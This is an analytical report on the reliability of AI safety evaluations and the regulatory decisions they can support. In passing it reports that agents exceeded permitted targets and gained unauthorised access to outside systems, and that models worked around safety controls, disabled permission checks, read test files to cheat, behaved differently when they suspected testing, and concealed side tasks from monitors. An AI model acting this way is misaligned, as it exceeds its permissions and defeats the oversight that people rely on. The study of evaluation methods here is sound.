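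Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. These results do not show a single trend, so whether the model became safer depends on how much weight each danger gets. Developers have little to gain from publishing declines like these, which makes their system cards more credible.

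Whether a new model appears safer can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit. Anthropic gave both comparisons, but a developer that gave only one could have reported either progress or decline from the same score.

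### Tests at their limits and tests that change

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did in none.

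Zero failures in a test rules out only high failure rates. Businesses may give an agent millions of tasks, so even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would matter, and OpenAI would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule that out with 95% confidence. Once a model has zero failures, the test also can't measure any further improvement.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, raises a different doubt, that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the test as a trap. The test used some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second solution in the surrounding test software, where a model was not supposed to look. The critic cannot show that Astra recognised the trap, but a score of zero does not rule this out. OpenAI partly conceded the point six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it added that an absence of observed failures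 does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

On the same day, OpenAI renamed a section on models that reason about how they will be graded and revised its substance. Anyone comparing that section with a later card now has to check which version of the measure each uses. OpenAI recorded the revision in a public change log, so the change is at least easy to find.

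A test can also become too easy to tell strong models apart. This seems to have happened to Anthropic's test of whether a model can run a covert influence campaign, and the company called the result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive. Developers have to replace such tests with harder ones. They can still track the trend by running the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of comparing scores from two different tests.

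### Results before and after safeguards

A safeguard is anything added to reduce harm, from safety training to a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Better safeguards can make a product safer even when the model beneath it is more dangerous. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of requests and a filter blocks 80% of those answers, so users receive harmful answers to 2% of the requests. If the next model gives harmful answers to 20% of the same requests but a better filter blocks 95% of them, users receive harmful answers to only 1%.

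The second pair of figures is the relevant one for ordinary users, while the first matters if someone gets past the filter, steals the model or has permission to use it with fewer restrictions, as Mythos customers do. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should therefore publish both, and found that most published only one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. If o1's safeguards had failed, it might have been about as dangerous as GPT-4o. The researchers could not test the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute.

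Anthropic's recent cards are clearer about which configuration each test used. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own chat site. When tested as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Neither result would be a fair baseline if the next card tested only the product with its safeguards in place.

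### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

Measuring models in real use avoids the problem of evaluation awareness almost entirely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, and how much better an updated GPT-5 model responded to them.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
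| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users active in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Desired responses on a hard test, old and new GPT-5 | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The psychosis figures cover "possible signs" of an emergency. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Emotional reliance means potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of relationships or obligations.

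These percentages measure users' exposure to undesired responses, not any resulting harm. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's own guidelines. For real use, the company published only the relative fall in such responses, not how common they were before or after. A fall of 65% could be from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to 1.05%.

Three measures of the new model's improvement in responding to psychosis and mania give different results. Undesired responses fell by 89% on the hard test (from 73% to 8%), by 65% in real use, and by 39% according to clinicians. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons start from the GPT-5 of August 2025. The clinicians' figure may be lower because that version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, or because the clinicians were stricter than the automated judge. The clinicians agreed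 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The hard test probably exaggerates progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each respond badly to a random 10% of requests. If a developer collects 1,000 requests that the first model got wrong, the second will get about 900 of them right, an apparent gain due entirely to regression to the mean. Running the first model again on the same requests would expose the error, because it too would get about 900 right. But a test built from one model's lasting weaknesses would still favour any successor with different weaknesses.

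The figures from real use don't have that fault and are the better evidence, but they reflect the whole product, not just the model. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

Detection is the weak point in OpenAI's estimate of how many users are at risk. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are truly at risk. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%. If OpenAI cut the false flags to 0.02%, the total would drop to about 1,000, or 0.10%. The estimate would fall by a third with no change in anyone's mental health. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events, and that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

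OpenAI warns that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones", because its definitions and methods will develop and its users' behaviour will change. It still considers the measurements an important way to track progress. They could serve that purpose if, whenever it changed methods, OpenAI applied the old and new ones to the same sample of conversations and published both results. Its methods have since been changing, and its *Update on mental health-related work* describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

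Another company's estimate would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies used the same definition of a warning sign, had detectors with the same rates of missed cases and false alarms, and counted the same thing, whether users or messages. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is seven times as high for users as for messages. A weekly count of users also rises with use, since someone who sends 200 messages has more chances to be flagged than someone who sends two. People who use a chatbot for companionship will also express more distress to it than people who use one mainly for programming, however well either chatbot responds. A lower percentage might therefore reflect healthier users, less use or a worse detector.

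### The developers' replies and monitoring of real use

Developers acknowledge that evaluation awareness weakens their tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the better behaviour of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 under observation was not malicious. That may be so, but a regulator also needs to know how the model behaves when it does not think it is being observed.

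One response to models detecting safety tests is to make the tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. OpenAI draws some of its test requests from real conversations, and its *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult ones more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

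If the capture rate, the share of incidents that monitoring catches, falls from one model to the next, fewer incidents will be recorded even if the newer model behaves no better. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's monitors caught the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined. But the card also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly describes better results on alignment tests at OpenAI, along with reasoning that is harder to monitor.

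Incidents at Anthropic show how much a developer's incident count depends on its search. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that case to January. A better search had therefore raised the count by a third without any new failure. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

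### Outside evaluators with inside access

METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, without pay. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary (METR, 2026), Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary's observations date from 23 September, more than six weeks before the release, and it refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

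Anthropic and OpenAI announced a new kind of arrangement with outside evaluators in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

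Apollo's approach is to test specific claims that a developer makes about its safety. For monitoring, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes checking whether monitors cover every internal use of a model and whether they would detect an agent running without permission. These checks matter for trends because they could reveal a change in the monitors' capture rate that a count of incidents would hide. Evaluators inside a company could also see whether it changed a test between two models, trained a model on something similar to the test, or left a bad result out of the model card.

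How much testing outsiders do depends on the scope they agree with the developer and on whether they keep their access. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its Mythos 5.1 card itself, and eWeek reports that Anthropic kept the model out of AISI's pre-release testing. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before release, so its series of pre-release tests for Mythos has a gap at 5.1.

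## The same tests applied to models from several developers

Because each developer chooses its own tests, nobody can rank models by comparing system cards. A shared test, run by an outsider or a competitor, is a better basis for a ranking, but it may still suit one developer's models better than another's.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Of these, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. All the models received the same requests, and both developers relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

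OpenAI had built several of the tests around weaknesses in its own models. One checks whether a model keeps following the instructions given at the start of a conversation when a user pushes against them. Testers had searched for messages that could make particular models break those instructions, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. They could have scored higher without being better than o3 at following instructions, because nobody had searched for messages that work against Claude.

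Another test used 13 simulated tasks, each run 100 times, that tempted a model to break a promise or lie about its work. Most of these tasks also came from attempts to defeat OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which probably favoured Claude, yet there was almost no difference between the two developers' models. This result is therefore weak evidence in favour of OpenAI's models.

Testing every model the same way can also be unfair. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and not give away answers, then had simulated students try to extract them. OpenAI's models can receive such rules in a developer message, a separate channel for the business that builds a product. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI did not use developer messages in the main comparison. When it did use them, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. The main comparison therefore understated how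 well OpenAI's models would follow the rules in a product that used developer messages.

In a jailbreak test of 60 questions, each in about 20 variations, Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and attributed most of the gap to the automated judge, which made more mistakes on Claude's answers and often failed to recognise refusals that politely redirected the user. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly weaker after this check.

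In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the ranking depended on what counted as safe. The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more of them and made more errors. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 wrong, the first gives 35 fewer wrong answers but also 35 fewer right ones, and both are right half the time when they answer. On one of the tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers.

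When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models but was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic also found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in every model except o3.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against sweeping claims. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that Anthropic called the science of such tests "new and far from mature". VentureBeat reports that the companies still thought the exercise would help businesses choose models. It could show a business which kinds of failure to check for, but it gave little basis for choosing between o3 and Claude Opus 4.

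### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI measures models' hacking ability by asking them to break into simulated company networks. A high score means a model is more dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for its hardest network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave three OpenAI models the same goal, with their safeguards against cyberattacks turned off.

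GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 78%. A model with that rate would fail three times in a row only about 1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for Sol's failures.

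Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so success rates cannot distinguish them. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra on the same task.

All three models come from OpenAI, so these results so far show only a trend within one developer, measured by an outside evaluator. AISI expects to test other developers' models later. A second evaluator, Irregular, has confirmed part of the trend. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says that average success on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. The two evaluators used different tests, so a quirk of either test is unlikely to explain the result.

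AISI has compared different developers' models on an earlier, weakly defended network, using a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

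The difference between 6 and 3 successes in 10 is about 1.4 standard errors, so these results can't establish that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's more cautious conclusion that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview. Counting completed steps could distinguish models with fewer runs, because failed attempts also provide information. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average.

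### A setup error that helped the models

AISI misconfigured its hardest network, so the models could reach some protected systems from their starting position without first doing the work the test was supposed to require.

If all three models had the same extra access, AISI can still compare their performance on the network as it was set up. Sol's failure is even stronger evidence of its limits, because the test was easier than intended. The success of the two Astra models is weaker evidence of how they would have done on the intended test. If they had failed that test too, all three models would have scored zero and the test would have shown no difference between them.

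The error matters more for comparisons with models that AISI tests later. If AISI corrects it and another developer's model then succeeds in 6 of 12 runs, that model will look about half as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it faced a harder test. If the new model succeeds in all 12 runs of the harder test, AISI can at least conclude that it is highly capable. To compare the models fairly, AISI would have to run an Astra model on the corrected network or the new model on both versions.

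The comparison would also apply only to the test conditions. Zorz notes that the network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and that it lacked the cloud services most organisations use. A model that is better at breaking into this network may not be better at breaking into a typical company's.

### Budgets and tools

A test of an AI agent needs a limit on how long the agent can work. Evaluators usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 70 million, the model would have succeeded in at most 6 of its 12 runs, unless it had worked differently under the limit. AISI has found that raising such limits changes models' measured abilities and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

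A test can treat models equally by giving each the same number of tokens or the same budget. The Decoder reports that 100 million tokens on AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. One attempt with Claude therefore cost about as much as 71 with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had only a 3% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. Equal token limits show which model is more capable, but a ranking based on equal spending is more relevant to attackers with little money.

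Models also depend on surrounding software that lets them run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes. An evaluator who has spent months adapting this software to one developer's models may get weaker results from another's. On AISI's hacking tests, recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI says it may have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune them for its tests, so some of that gap may be due to the lack of tuning.

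Models given the same test may not attempt the same task. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If one model finds the answer in the test files while another carries out the attack, their scores measure different abilities. One model may also recognise more readily than another that it is being tested, and change its behaviour.

### Safeguards on or off

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, and the order can change when safeguards are on. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

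On these figures, Astra would help with 8.5% of such requests and Sol with 41%. Astra would therefore be the safer product for attacks that both models can carry out, but Sol is safer for those that only Astra can carry out, such as breaking into AISI's hardest network, however seldom Sol refuses. The calculation is rough because an attacker can try again after a refusal and OpenAI and AISI used different requests. Still, neither set of results can rank the two models for every kind of attack.

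### Grades against a reference system

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, gives models broad grades to avoid ranking them in detail. Version 1.0 of its safety test AILuminate, released in December 2024, has 24,000 requests covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. MLCommons published half for practice and kept the other half secret for official tests. A group of AI judges marks each answer as safe or unsafe.

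AILuminate grades a model by comparing its share of unsafe answers with that of a reference system based on small open-weight models. If the reference gave unsafe answers to 2% of requests, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% unsafe | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Under half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
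| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | Over 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

Broad grades hide many differences too small to matter, but also some large ones. Models with 1.1% and 2.9% unsafe answers would both be graded "good", and a model with a true rate of exactly 1% could be graded "good" or "very good" by chance. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good", GPT-4o was "good" and no model was "excellent".

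The reference system gives readers something concrete to compare a model with, but it makes trends harder to interpret. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer one, a model's grade could fall even if its answers hadn't changed. Only the "excellent" grade is a fixed standard, and even a perfectly safe model would miss it if the judges wrongly marked 0.2% of its answers as unsafe.

Keeping half the requests secret prevents developers from training on the official test, but they can still train on similar requests in the practice set. The first version also used only single requests, so its grades do not cover long conversations or agents.

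### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer can gain an advantage on a shared test by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' preferences, not safety, but selecting the best result works the same way on safety tests.

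"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of their models privately, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Suppose a developer has 27 equally safe versions, each of which gives harmful answers to 5% of requests. If it tests each on a separate sample of 500 requests, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The lowest will typically be about 3%, roughly two standard deviations below the true rate. A competitor that tests only one equally safe version can expect to score 5%.

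Testing many versions of a model is worthwhile if they really differ, because the developer may find a safer one. But the chosen version may have scored well partly by luck, and running it on new requests would separate that luck from real improvement. The evaluator would also have to check that the developer released the version that was tested.

The paper also found that developers differed widely in how much data they had received from Chatbot Arena. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. In an experiment, training on such data produced relative gains of up to 112% on a test resembling Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Choosing among many versions gives a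 statistical advantage whoever is right about those parts.

### Grading developers on what they publish

Some comparisons grade the developer instead of testing its models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, covers nine developers. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and each developer's overall score is the average across the areas. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The experts used the same evidence sheets and grading scale for every developer, but could decide how to weight the indicators within an area.

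*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. It scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The last column of the table gives these scores, and the other scores come from the Index.

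| Developer | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Grade for safety framework | Answered the Index's survey | Score in framework study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | C- | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D- | Yes | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D- | No | No framework |
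| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | No | No framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No framework |

The five developers that answered the Index's survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Their answers may have raised their grades by supplying evidence, or developers with better practices may have been more willing to answer. Taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so it affects the grade directly. For the first time, xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but the experts also criticised it for serious incidents, including sexual images of minors generated with its product Grok.

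Only four indicators are scores on safety tests, and all four belong to the area called current harms. That area also covers incidents and is the closest of the six to actual outcomes. If developers were ranked on that area alone, Meta would fall from fourth place to joint sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume developers' official reports are truthful.

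The Index therefore measures disclosure and documented practice more than the safety of models. This has some value, because outsiders can't check a precaution that a developer keeps secret. But two equally careful developers will get different grades if one publishes more.

The Index also tries to track each developer over time, and kept 35 indicators from its previous edition. The two new indicators, on major incidents and military use, count toward the current harms grade, so they may account for a change in that grade. OpenAI's trend depends on how its score of 2.28 is rounded. The results table lists it as a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text calls it a C+, which would mean no change.

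Stelling and colleagues say they score only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the developer keeps it. As an example of a commitment that wasn't kept, they cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a system card despite promising to share test results. A careful developer with few written commitments could therefore score below a careless one with many.

Meta scores one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind in the study, but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. A one-point gap is also too small to support a ranking. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would reverse the order, and the researchers accept that reasonable people might disagree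 about such scores.

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this involvement, but it still makes G42's rank harder to trust. The study also leaves out developers that published no framework, including Mistral and Z.ai, which had both promised one. Cohere therefore ranks last with a weak framework, while developers that broke their promise are not ranked.

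The scores may be better suited to tracking changes in one developer's framework, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. The researchers intend to keep their method fixed so that this is possible, though SaferAI's first assessment is not comparable because it used all public documents. Framework scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 version, which it replaced in February 2026. The Index's experts criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to unilaterally pause development.

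### When a shared test supports a ranking

A shared test can support a ranking of two models if their scores differ by more than the remaining differences in testing could explain. Evaluators can check this by repeating the test with other tools, a larger budget or a different judge. They should also use questions that neither developer helped write, and test the versions that the public will use.

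The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the 2025 joint exercise meet much of this standard. Both models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the reasoning models, even after OpenAI's staff checked the judge's mistakes, and Anthropic's separate tests also raised concerns about misuse. OpenAI had no commercial reason to make its own models look worse than Claude. A regulator could therefore reasonably have ranked the two models below o3 and Claude Opus 4 for resistance to misuse, without ranking o3 and Claude Opus 4 against each other.

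For models whose scores are closer, evaluators could publish two results each, one with standard tools and settings and one with the best setup the model's developer can provide. Both tests should use the same secret questions. If the same model does better both times, its lead does not depend on which of the two setups is used. If the order changes, the first result is more useful to people who will use the models with standard tools, and the second to people who can adapt the tools to each model.

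## Which regulatory decisions each kind of evidence can support

The more harm a mistaken decision would do, the more reliable the safety figure behind it has to be. A mistaken inspection wastes a few days, while a mistaken ban can ruin a company. For example, death ratios were not reliable enough for ranking English hospitals, but they were good enough to help choose which ones to inspect.

Every decision depends on a claim, such as "these cars are too dangerous for freeways". If a regulator thinks the claim has probability p, acting on it does less expected harm than not acting when

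p > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act).

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as opening an unnecessary inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile once the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. If suspending a safe product would do as much harm as leaving a dangerous one in use, suspension is worthwhile only when that probability is above 50%. Someone who considers an undeserved fine three times as bad as a missed one would want a 75% probability that the fine is deserved. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but evidence that justifies an inquiry may clearly fall well short of justifying a fine.

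### Seven decisions

| Decision | Claim that must be true | Evidence that can show it | Cost of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an inquiry | Something may be seriously wrong | One serious event, a worsening trend or an unusual figure | Wasted staff time, or a danger that continues |
| Directing inspections | Faults are likelier here than elsewhere | A rough ranking or repeated alarms, checked against random visits | Wasted visits, or faults in places nobody visits |
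| Expanding a permit or lifting a restriction | The product is safe enough in the new conditions, and any known fault is gone | Results from those conditions, compared with a fixed standard | Injuries, or delay to a safe product |
| Suspension or penalty | For a suspension, continued use is too dangerous; for a penalty, the developer broke a rule | Verified events, or an audited rate above a legal limit | Undeserved losses and less honest reporting, or continued danger |
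| A minimum standard for all | Products that fail it are too dangerous, and everyone's results mean the same thing | Evidence of harm at that level, with a common test or audited rates | Safe products kept out, or dangerous ones let in |
| Payment by rank | The order is right wherever the payment changes | Audited rates that differ by more than the remaining errors | Money for the wrong organisations, and gaming |
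| A public ranking | People who choose a higher-ranked product will usually be safer | The same, for the reader's own kind of use | Misled users, unfair damage to reputations, and gaming |

A safety trend within one developer can justify an inquiry by itself. It can also help a regulator decide whether a particular fault is gone. It cannot support the last three decisions, which all require comparable figures for different developers.

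### Inquiries and inspections

Opening an inquiry requires the least evidence because it commits the regulator only to asking questions. A worsening trend is enough to justify one, even if a break in the series might explain the trend, because the regulator can then check for a break. At Mid Staffordshire, inspecting the wards early would have done far less harm than accepting that poor records explained the high death ratio.

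Regulators should not need a bad figure to open an inquiry, however, because a good average is a weak reason to ignore a serious event. Cruise had one of the better disengagement rates in California in 2019, and a single crash revealed Pony.ai's rounding fault.

A rough ranking can help direct inspections, because errors in the middle of the order hardly matter. But a regulator that visits only organisations with high reported rates will keep missing those that undercount their incidents. In the opening example, it would visit A and miss B, the more dangerous developer. A few random visits would catch some of these cases. They would also show how much the reported rates help in choosing where to inspect, which Keogh's review of 14 English trusts could not show because it had no comparison group.

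### Why improvement and first place do not prove safety

To decide whether a developer may expand, a regulator needs to know the level of danger, which a trend does not show. A trend is reliable when the capture rate cancels out, but the calculation that cancels it also removes the level. A fall of 50% could be from 2 events per million to 1, or from 800 to 400. If people would accept at most 100 events per million, a developer that starts at 800 and halves its rate every year will take three years to reach that limit.

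With Mythos 5.1, for example, the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell by more than half, but the remaining 30% would still be alarming if the scenarios resembled ordinary use.

A ranking also can't show whether a product is safe enough, which regulators can judge only against a fixed standard. Some developer always comes first, even if all of them are dangerous. In the comparison by Stelling's group, Anthropic's safety framework came first of 12 with a score of only 34%.

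The evidence also has to come from the conditions in which people will use the product. Waymo's good record on city streets, for example, is a poor argument for letting its cars back on freeways. An AI developer that wants to offer a restricted model to the public would need results obtained with the safeguards and users of the wider release.

A trend helps a regulator most in deciding whether to lift a restriction, because the regulator has already identified a fault and can check whether it still occurs. Even then, fixing the fault may leave other dangers in place. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV reinstated the permit it had withdrawn from Pony.ai after the crash, then suspended it again over a problem with the company's test drivers. The correction of the rounding fault had given the DMV no information about how Pony.ai chose its drivers.

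### Penalties, standards and payments

A suspension protects people from future harm, so a regulator can justify it without showing that anyone broke a rule. The regulator may also act on less evidence if waiting is dangerous and the suspension is brief. A penalty is for something the developer has already done. Later improvement may be a reason to reduce the penalty, but it does not undo what the developer did.

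Fines based on reported rates discourage reporting. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that reports more than 7.5 harmful answers per million. Developer A could avoid the fine without preventing any harm by letting its capture rate fall from 90% to 70%, which would cut its reported rate from 9 to 7 per million. Regulators can more safely fine developers for hiding events, breaking a specific rule, or having a true rate that an audit has found to be too high.

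If auditors can only establish a range for a developer's true failure rate, a regulator enforcing a minimum standard for all developers can judge that developer by the worst plausible figure in the range. Better monitoring narrows the range, so this approach would give developers a reason to find their own failures, whereas a limit on reported events discourages them from looking. However, a small developer with little data may fail the standard even though its product is safe.

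When payment depends on rank, the ranking needs to be accurate only where the payment changes. Medicare penalizes the worst quarter of hospitals, for example, so only errors near that cut-off matter. If payments instead changed gradually over the range in which hospitals' ranks are uncertain, a small error in rank would change a hospital's payment only slightly. Hospitals that count fewer of their infections would still have an advantage.

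Publishing a ranking is the hardest decision to support with evidence, because readers use rankings for purposes the regulator cannot foresee. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child and a bank choosing a coding agent may need opposite rankings. Unless the evidence shows that the higher-ranked product is safer for both, the regulator has to publish separate rankings.

### When a higher reported rate means a higher true rate

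Since a reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the capture rate, a regulator can test whether a ranking is justified. The developer with the higher reported rate has the higher true rate for certain only if

ratio of reported rates > largest plausible ratio of capture rates,

where both ratios put the developer that reports more in the numerator.

In the opening example, the ranking fails the test because the ratio of reported rates (9/6, or 1.5) is smaller than the ratio of capture rates (0.9/0.4, or 2.25).

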